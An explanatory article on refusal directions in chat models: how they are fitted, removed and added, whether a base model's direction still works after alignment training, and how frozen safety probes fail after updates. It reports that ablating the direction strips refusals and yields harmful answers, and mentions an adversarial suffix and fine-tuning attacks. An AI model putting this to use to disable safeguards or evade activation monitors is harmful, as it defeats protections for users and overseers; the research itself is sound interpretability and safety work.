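# Refusal directions in language models, and whether a base model's direction still works after alignment training

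## What a refusal direction is and what it would mean for one to go stale

A refusal direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations that affects whether the model refuses a request. Removing it makes the model refuse less often, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one in each of the 13 open chat models they examined (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and researchers can fit a similar direction in the base model too. Whether the base model's direction still works in the chat model depends a good deal on how "works" is defined.

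### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

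In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the vector at each position is a running sum. It starts as a representation of the token alone, and every layer adds its output to it. Leaving out some details, Arditi and colleagues write the step from layer $l$ to the next, at token position $i$, as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

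The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the same and earlier positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add or subtract a vector at some layer, and all later layers receive the altered sum.

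Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no position before the end of a request can carry information about the whole request. In a chat model, fixed markers just after the request close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues take their measurements at these markers.

### Concepts as directions

The best-known early example of a concept stored as a direction comes from word vectors. Adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives a point near "queen", and adding roughly the same vector to "man" gives a point near "woman". A concept is a linear feature when moving along one line in the space means more or less of that concept, and the line gives the feature's direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such directions to sliders that the model sets differently for each input.

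Some concepts are not represented as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. There is evidence against the strong version. For example, several language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is so hard to refute that it offers little assurance about any particular concept. How well a linear classifier can detect a concept also depends on how the concept is worded. Linear classifiers reading a model of the board game Othello were right only 62–75% of the time about whether a disc was black or white, but 99% of the time about whether it was "mine" or "yours".

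Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear feature is well defined only when it specifies a model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A claim about a refusal direction in a base model is therefore separate from a claim about one in its chat model, and evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other.

Measuring a concept also differs from changing it. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a property from the model's activations. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does. Theory that Lee and colleagues review shows that the two uses agree under a suitable choice of geometry, but only for the model's last layer. Refusal experiments also intervene in earlier layers, where no such theorem guarantees that a direction that works well for probing will also work well for steering.

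### From base model to chat model

A base model can continue any document. It has no settled habit of answering questions, or of declining to, though it sometimes does both. Post-training (also called alignment training) turns it into an assistant, usually in this order:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Some of these may be refusals.
- Preference optimisation, in which it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method.
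- Reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a score for them from a learned judge or from a program that checks the result.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this sequence in *Olmo 3* for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens before post-training started. The researchers also released saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from the end of every stage, so outsiders can compare the model before and after each one.

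The order has exceptions. One Olmo 3 variant goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. Base training can also include instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added some in a late phase to prepare the model for later training. If such a base model already has something like a refusal direction, that instruction data could be a source of it, along with ordinary web text.

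A piece of mathematics bears on what the later stages can do. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, restate a known result for training that maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible final model is

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ an answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero. On this idealised account, some tendency to refuse must exist before preference optimisation begins. It could come from pretraining or from SFT, and the formula concerns outputs only, so it leaves open what happens to any direction inside the model.

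### How close two directions are

The usual measure of agreement between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Length plays no part.

Cosines between random directions tend to be much closer to zero in high-dimensional spaces than in three dimensions. If a fixed direction is the first axis of a $d$-dimensional space, its cosine with a random vector of length one is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same expected value, so each averages $1/d$, and a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this size as about 0.051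 for 384 dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016.

A cosine of 0.3 between an old and a new refusal direction is thus about 19 standard deviations from what two random directions would give, but it is still low, corresponding to an angle of about 73°. The mismatch weakens removal more than addition. If an activation lies exactly along the new direction, removing its component along the old one leaves 91% of its extent along the new direction ($1 - 0.3^2$). Adding the old vector gives 30% of the push along the new direction that a new vector of equal length would give.

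This baseline is weaker for real activations, because they are not randomly oriented. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds that the vectors language models assign to individual tokens mostly have positive cosines, sometimes well above zero. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports that a few coordinates with very large values dominate raw cosines. In one model family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending only on which prompts were used in the fit. Tsatsos rescales the coordinates first, and also compares the direction being studied with 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These controls are a better baseline than pure chance. A cosine of 0.3 rules out two independent random directions, but does not by itself establish that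 the vectors share anything specific to refusal.

### Four things that can happen to an old direction

Suppose a researcher fits a direction in a base model and carries it over to the chat model. The natural comparison is the native direction, the one fitted in the chat model itself. The old direction can fall short in four ways:

- It points elsewhere than the native direction (rotation).
- Harmful and harmless prompts no longer score differently along it (lost separation).
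- Adding it no longer causes refusal of harmless requests (failed addition).
- Removing it no longer prevents refusal of harmful requests (failed removal).

People use "stale" for all four. For refusal, the word is best kept for a direction that changes the later model's refusal behaviour much less than that model's own direction does. Rotation and lost separation are at most reasons to suspect that a direction is stale.

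The old and native directions can differ even when the old one still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that the residual stream has only two numbers. In the base model, harmful requests sit at (3, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0), so the old direction is (3, 0). Post-training leaves the first number alone and puts a new signal in the second. Harmful requests now sit at (3, 4) and harmless ones still at (0, 0), so the native direction is (3, 4). The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, but the separation along the old direction is still 3 against 0. How the old direction affects behaviour depends entirely on how the later layers use the two numbers.

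| The invented chat model refuses when | Adding the old direction to a harmless request | Removing the old direction from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| the second number exceeds 2 | no refusal | still refuses |
| either number exceeds 2 | refuses | still refuses |
| both numbers exceed 2 | no refusal | no longer refuses |

The native direction passes both tests under every rule. Cosine and separation do not distinguish the three rows. Adding a direction can also still cause refusal after separation along it has disappeared. If post-training had moved harmful requests to (0, 4), every prompt would score zero along the old direction, but adding that direction would still trigger a refusal under the "either" rule.

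If the old and native directions have a cosine of exactly 1, removing one is the same operation as removing the other, so the old direction cannot fail at removal if the native one succeeds. Adding the old vector can still fail, because addition also depends on the vector's length, and the old one may be too short.

In real models, Tsatsos found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts can rotate without the two classes becoming much harder to separate. Tsatsos compared base models from four families with their instruction-tuned successors and with reasoning models trained on another model's outputs. The direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but a probe trained on the base model separated the two classes about as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main prompt set. Tsatsos didn't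 measure refusals, so the result doesn't show whether adding or removing the base model's direction would still change them.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that a base model's refusal direction mostly fails to steer the finished chat model. They also tested an intermediate version of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through SFT only. Adding the base model's direction to this version raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.01 to 0.85, but removing the direction left its refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 0.99. This matches the middle row of the table. The evidence that removal failed is weaker than it looks, though, because removing the SFT model's own direction only lowered the rate to 0.79.

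### Why it matters whether the direction survives

One reason to test whether a base model's refusal direction still works is that the result would be evidence about what alignment training does. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, on which a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and post-training mainly teaches format and style. If that holds for refusal, alignment training strengthens something already present and the base model's direction should still mostly work, whereas it should fail if training builds a new mechanism. Neither inference is certain. In the invented case, the old direction can fail both behavioural tests even though the base model's signal is intact, because training added a second signal.

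Laubrock's own experiments suggest a third possibility, that training changes how a model uses what it already represents. In all the models tested, probes distinguished true from false negated statements with accuracy at or near ceiling. Several base models' answers did not reflect this information, and post-training corrected them. Probes also did well on a second task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, but there post-training made the models' answers worse on average. Neither task involves refusal, and training may affect directions for different concepts differently. Du and colleagues found that a direction for truthfulness kept nearly all its effect from base model to chat model.

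The other reason is practical. Some developers use a probe to flag harmful requests to a deployed model, and they may not refit it as the model changes. The probe only has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it can keep doing so after the same vector has become useless for steering. Evidence about monitors therefore doesn't establish whether the vector still affects the model's behaviour.

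The evidence on monitors is mixed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for two chat models and then updated the models. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests after a common lightweight form of fine-tuning, compared with about 2% after weight compression. Probes separating safe from unsafe prompts on a refusal benchmark held up best, with drops that large in 8% of tests across all updates. But on the same benchmark, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports AUC losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 in one small model after fine-tuning on refusals. Duan found that retraining the probe recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models usually still represent the distinction, but along a different direction.

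A monitor can also fail while its AUC stays high, because AUC measures ranking and a deployed monitor needs a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and then swapped in updated models. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose to 15%, while AUC changed by less than 0.006 in every such test.

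## How a refusal direction is computed and tested

The usual method for finding a refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, and later studies often reuse or adapt it. The method compares a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to produce many candidate vectors. It then selects the candidate whose removal most reduces refusal, among those that pass a few other checks.

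### Two sets of prompts and a difference in means

The method starts with 128 harmful instructions from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A separate validation set, with 32 instructions of each kind, is used to choose among candidate directions. None of these instructions appears in the final tests.

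Arditi and colleagues run each instruction through the model and record the residual stream at every layer $l$ and at every marker position $i$ after the request. Averaging over the harmful instructions gives a mean activation $\mu_i^{(l)}$, and averaging over the harmless ones gives $\nu_i^{(l)}$. The candidate direction is the difference in means:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Llama-3 8B has five marker tokens after the request and 32 layers, so it has 160 candidates.

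Averaging cancels random variation within each set but not other systematic differences between the sets, such as topic or phrasing, so a candidate direction may reflect those as well as harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does, and allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The method therefore depends on behavioural tests.

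### Removing and adding a direction

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation $x$ its component along the direction. With $\hat r$ as the vector $r$ scaled to length one,

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x).$$

Arditi and colleagues do this at every token position and in every layer, both before and after the attention step. Activation addition is simpler,

$$x' = x + r,$$

and they apply it at every token position but only in the layer that the vector came from.

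Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the mean activation is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ = (2, 0) and $\hat r$ = (1, 0). A harmful request with activation (2.5, 0.7) has a component of 2.5 along $\hat r$, and ablation changes the activation to (0, 0.7). Adding $r$ to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean, (3, 1).

In the example, ablation sends both means to (0, 1). A harmful request therefore doesn't end up looking like a typical harmless one, and harmless requests move too, which is one reason to check how ablation affects ordinary behaviour. Subtracting $r$ would move the harmful mean exactly to the harmless one, but it would also move the harmless mean to (−1, 1), where no normal prompt lies. Real models show the same trade-off. In Llama-3 8B, ablation and subtraction both cut refusal of harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.01, but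 the model's prediction loss on its own answers to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.441 under subtraction and to 0.213 under ablation.

### Choosing one candidate

Generating and grading full answers for every candidate would take a long time, so Arditi and colleagues use a shortcut. Each model family tends to open its refusals with one or two particular tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot" in Llama-3. They add up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the answer and convert the sum $P$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. A value of zero means that a refusal is as likely as not. Each candidate then gets three scores on the validation prompts:

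- **Effect of ablation:** the average log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts with the candidate removed. Lower is better.
- **Effect of addition:** the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts with the candidate added. This has to be above zero.
- **Change on harmless prompts:** how far ablation shifts the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. This has to be below 0.1.

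The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over tokens $t$ is $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, and is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The researchers also exclude the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might merely stop the model from producing the word "I". They then select the remaining candidate with the lowest ablation score.

The table gives the scores of the winning direction in each of the 13 chat models. Layer numbers start from zero.

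| Chat model | Layer / total layers | Effect of ablation | Effect of addition | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 / 24 | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 / 32 | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 / 40 | −5.1 | 1.6 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 / 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | 20 / 32 | −6.7 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | 37 / 60 | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 / 18 | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
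| Gemma 7B | 14 / 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 / 32 | −5.3 | 5.9 | 0.073 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 / 40 | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 / 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 / 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 / 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

For Llama-3 8B, log-odds of −9.7 correspond to a probability of about 1 in 17,000 that the answer opens like a refusal. The weakest entry, the addition score for Llama-3 70B, corresponds to a probability of only about 53%. The selection also depends on the cut-offs, since a KL limit of 0.09 instead of 0.1 would have ruled out the directions selected for Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B. Arditi and colleagues describe their selection as heuristic and probably not optimal, and present the result mainly as proof that such directions exist. Other ways to fit a direction can give quite different vectors.

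### Results on the 13 chat models

The main tests used 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Arditi and colleagues gave each answer two scores. The refusal score shows whether the answer contains any of a dozen stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model from Meta that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

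Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and usually answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the share of safe answers from 0.97 to 0.15. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each share is at most 0.05, so changes this large are well beyond what sampling noise would produce.

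The two scores can disagree, so a low refusal score doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harmful answers. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one model with its refusal direction removed explained that it isn't, which is a safe answer without a refusal phrase. Another model opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuning attacks, compared a phrase-based score with a later version of Llama Guard on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. The two disagreed on about 11% of the answers, and in 92% of those disagreements the answer had no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe.

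Results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, show that the effect of removing the direction can depend on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Arditi and colleagues tested six models on 159 harmful requests. With the direction removed, the three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84% of the requests, up from 7–10%. The three Llama-2 models did so for 61–80% without a system prompt, but for only 4–23% with Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe. The prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation, because giving the same prompt to two of the Qwen models made little difference.

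Removing the refusal direction did little harm to general ability. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within the original models' 99% confidence intervals in most cases; Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were exceptions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

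With the direction removed, Llama-3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to, so the removal did more than block certain words.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it necessary because removing it mostly stops a particular model from refusing particular prompts, and sufficient because adding it makes the model refuse a request that it would otherwise answer. Later layers still have to turn the added vector into a refusal.

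A direction can be sufficient or necessary without being both. In the invented chat model, the old direction was sufficient but not necessary under the "either" rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the "both" rule.

A direction can also be only partly necessary for a behaviour, as in the Llama-2 results with the default system prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives another example for a different behaviour, which it calls derailing. Adding a fitted direction could produce derailing, and removing it cut the number of derailed answers from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other.

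Neither property makes the direction unique. If a vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction the model uses, removing that vector leaves only 19% of the signal ($1 - 0.9^2$). That may be too little to trigger refusal if the signal has to pass a threshold, in which case many slightly different vectors would pass the removal test. Leung (2026) reproduced the method on a small model and notes in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* that showing one vector is enough to flip the behaviour doesn't establish that the model stores refusal along a single line.

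The removal test also needs a model that refuses often enough. Leung first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of harmful prompts, below the 50% minimum set in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had a refusal direction. The test has the same problem with a base model that seldom refuses. A researcher can still add a direction and look for new refusals, but there are few existing refusals to remove.

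### Why the tests need a random direction

Disturbing a model's activations in any direction can weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that adding random vectors raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Vectors that represent something can also weaken refusal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding the direction of a randomly chosen feature brought refusal of harmful prompts close to zero. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many candidate features. Scoring responses by key phrases exaggerates the effect, because gibberish contains no refusal phrase and so counts as compliance.

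The usual control is a random vector with the same norm as the fitted direction. Leung used this control on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and decided beforehand that a test would pass if refusal changed by at least 0.5 from the baseline and differed from the random control by at least 0.25. Removing the fitted direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 1.00 to 0.00, while removing a random one left it at 1.00. Adding the fitted direction raised refusal of harmless prompts from 0.16 to 0.84, while adding the random one gave 0.09. A second run with newly sampled prompts showed the same pattern.

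Matching the random vector's length to the fitted one's makes sense for addition, where a longer vector changes the activations more. It makes no difference for ablation, because the formula uses only $\hat r$, which always has length one. A random direction is also a weak control for ablation because removing it changes so little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it takes away on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.02%, while a fitted direction can take away far more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which concerns a different behaviour, acknowledges this problem in its own experiments. Its random control can't show whether an effect is specific to the fitted direction or would appear with any direction that the model measurably uses. That would take a control direction that the model uses just as much, which the researchers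 did not test.

Still, removing a random direction has some effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, it changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the number of derailed answers barely changed, falling from 21 to 19 in the first half and staying at 23 in the second.

Removing or adding random directions seems to disturb small models more easily. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B exactly unchanged, but removing random directions from the 1.7B version raised its rate of compliance with harmful prompts from 0.22 to 0.45. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found erratic behaviour in one 3B model when both directions defining the plane were random. A large effect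 from a fitted direction in a very small model is hard to interpret without a random-direction control on that same model.

Researchers have also built stricter controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares fitted vectors with three kinds:

- Random vectors of equal length, which rule out the size of the push as the explanation.
- Vectors fitted in the same way after shuffling the labels on the examples, which rule out the examples and the fitting procedure.
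- Vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the fitted one does, which rule out general disruption.

The fitted vectors changed behaviour by 0.124 on average on the paper's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. Each comparison used only 20 control vectors, so it could easily miss rare exceptions. Another control, used in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), is to ablate a direction found by the same fitting method that failed the initial checks. If this also changed behaviour, the ablation would be causing general damage.

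To test a base model's refusal direction in a chat model, researchers can compare it with a random direction, which gives a floor, and with the chat model's own refusal direction, which gives a ceiling. If the base model's direction does no better than the random one, it no longer works at all, but many results could fall between the floor and the ceiling.

### How later layers can restore what was removed

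A later layer can restore a signal that was removed at an earlier one. Arditi and colleagues prevent this by ablating the direction at every layer, but later layers might still produce a refusal through other directions.

Language models often compensate for damage in this way, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after disabling one attention layer during factual recall, the researchers saw another compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair across several model families after disabling single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two contributing mechanisms. The first is normalisation, in which the model rescales the residual stream before reading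 it out. When losing a component shortens the vector, this rescaling magnifies what remains. The second is a small set of neurons that offset the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. They were pushing against the signal all along, and removing the signal ends the push. To test this, they set the signal in a few key neurons to several levels instead of only deleting it. On their scale $\lambda$, +1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal for the opposite answer and 0 is the midpoint. A later component's contribution to the model's answer came out close to a straight line:

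$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

They call a component with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight, meaning that it supports the original answer more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the contributions at intermediate levels fairly well, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would more likely show a flat stretch followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues found the same response in the base versions of their models, so it doesn't seem to depend on post-training. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

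These experiments used true-or-false questions, not refusals. If refusal works similarly, some of it could remain after its main cause is removed, so a model could rely on the direction even if removing it did not stop refusals. Self-repair may explain why the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B changed so little when its own direction was removed, though a poorly fitted direction could also explain it.

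In the worked example with means of 3 and 1 along $\hat r$, the midpoint is 2, so the harmful mean is at $\lambda = +1$ and the harmless mean is at $\lambda = -1$. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is $\lambda = -2$, well past the harmless mean. How far ablation overshoots depends on where the two means lie, so it can be a larger intervention in one model than in another, or in a base model than in its chat model.

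### How an added vector produces refusal

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced what happens after a refusal vector enters the residual stream in three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

Attention heads do two separable things. A head first computes scores that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. It then copies information from those positions, after transforming it with a fixed matrix. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W$ is the copying matrix, the head's output is $\sum_j a_{ij} W x_j$. Adding $r$ at every position changes this to

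$$\sum_j a_{ij} W (x_j + r) = \sum_j a_{ij} W x_j + W r,$$

because the shares sum to one. This leaves out normalisation, which rescales the terms. Each head thus adds a fixed vector $Wr$ to its output, wherever it attends and whatever the prompt.

The added vector could also change the scores themselves. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\top} M x_j$ for some matrix $M$, and adding $r$ at both positions gives

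$$x_i^{\top} M x_j + x_i^{\top} M r + r^{\top} M x_j + r^{\top} M r.$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the shares computed from them, so only the third term can redirect attention (again leaving aside normalisation and how the model encodes position).

To measure how much each route matters, Cheng and colleagues generated answers with the vector in place but blocked one route at a time. For example, they froze the attention scores at their values without the vector. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model still answered with the refusal vector added, so low numbers mean the vector kept its effect. The last column averages the loss over two tests, adding the vector on harmless requests and subtracting it on harmful ones.

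| Blocked route | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – |
| Attention scores | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 8.83% |
| All changes to what heads copy | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 45.17% |

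Freezing the scores reduced the effect only slightly in all the models, while freezing what the heads copy removed most of it. The MLPs matter too. In Qwen 3 8B, blocking their direct input prevented more induced refusals than freezing what the heads copy. Cheng and colleagues didn't examine in detail what the MLPs do with the vector.

The copied vectors $Wr$ are often easier to interpret than $r$ itself. The researchers compared them with the vectors the model uses to choose output words. For one head in Gemma 2 2B, the closest words included "prohibition" and "forbidding". In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference-in-means vector had no close words related to refusal or harm, but several of its copied vectors did.

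Where attention heads attend may matter more for how a refusal signal first arises. Arditi and colleagues examined a nonsense string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when appended to a harmful request. The string drew the attention of key heads away from the request, and those heads then wrote much less of the refusal direction into the residual stream. Adding the vector by hand bypasses this attention step.

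Cheng and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of connections between model components that could reproduce the steering effect. About 10% of the connections from the steering layer onward recovered 85% of the effect, measured by the model's preference between the steered and unsteered next word. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

They repeated this in the two smaller models with two more refusal vectors, which they trained instead of computing from means. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector accounted for most of the effect of the others. Part of the reason may be that many coordinates hardly matter. They could set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, whereas a cosine counts every coordinate. All these vectors acted on the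 same layer of the same chat model, so the result doesn't show that a base model's direction would use the same connections, though a low cosine between an old and a new direction doesn't rule that out.

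## Why different fitting methods give different directions

Researchers compute refusal directions in several ways, and the results can differ a lot even within one layer of one model. The difference in means is the average shift in activations from harmless to harmful requests. A probe's weights give the direction that best separates the two kinds of request. Gradient descent can find a direction that best produces certain answers when added or removed. These directions would coincide if harmful and harmless requests differed only in the feature that drives refusal, and if that feature varied independently of everything else. Real requests also differ in topic, length and tone, and those differences affect each method differently.

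*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) keeps the difference in means but uses a new rule to choose among candidate directions from different layers and positions. The table lists what each method optimises.

| Method | What it optimises |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | Nothing directly; it is the average shift between the classes |
| Logistic regression | How well a weighted sum of the activations predicts each request's label |
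| Whitened difference in means | The distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class |
| Gradient fitting | How likely the model is to give chosen answers with the direction added or removed |
| COSMIC | How closely each class's activations resemble the other's after the intervention |

### A worked example with a confound

Suppose again that the residual stream has only two numbers. The first controls refusal, and the second reflects writing style and has no effect on refusal. Harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (1, 2). The second average differs because the people who wrote the harmful prompts had a different style. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, the first with variance 0.25 and the second with variance 4.

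The difference in means is $\delta$ = (1, 2). Its cosine with the first axis is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, so it points more towards style than towards refusal. A covariance-corrected direction takes the spread into account. With $\Sigma$ as the within-class covariance matrix, it is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{1}{0.25}, \tfrac{2}{4}\right) = (4, 0.5),$$

and its cosine with the first axis is 0.99.

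Ablating $\delta$ sends both class averages to (0, 0), which removes the average difference between the classes. But individual requests don't all sit at their class average. For example, a harmful request written in the usual style of harmless ones might sit at (1, 0). Ablating $\delta$ moves it only to (0.8, −0.4), which leaves most of its component on the axis that drives refusal. Ablating $w$ moves it to about (0.02, −0.12), which removes nearly all of that component.

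If both numbers follow normal distributions and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 0.5, it refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones before any intervention. The table gives the results for each direction, with both vectors scaled to the length of $\delta$ for addition.

| | Difference in means | Covariance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for harmful against harmless | 0.81 | 0.94 |
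| Refusal of harmless requests after addition | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Refusal of harmful requests after ablation | 29% | 0.2% |
| Refusal of harmless requests after ablation | 29% | 2% |

The difference in means detects harmful requests fairly well and causes refusal when added, but removing it leaves a good deal of refusal. The corrected direction does better on every row, but removing it leaves 1.85 of the original style difference of 2, so a new probe could still separate the classes with an AUC of about 0.75.

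The corrected direction does better here because style, the axis that varies most within each class, doesn't drive refusal. If it did, the difference in means would have a cosine of 0.89 with the axis that drives refusal, and the corrected direction would have a cosine of only 0.12.

### Reading a concept and moving it

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms from neuroimaging for this distinction, "filter" and "pattern". A linear probe gives a filter, which is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. The difference in means gives a pattern, which is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

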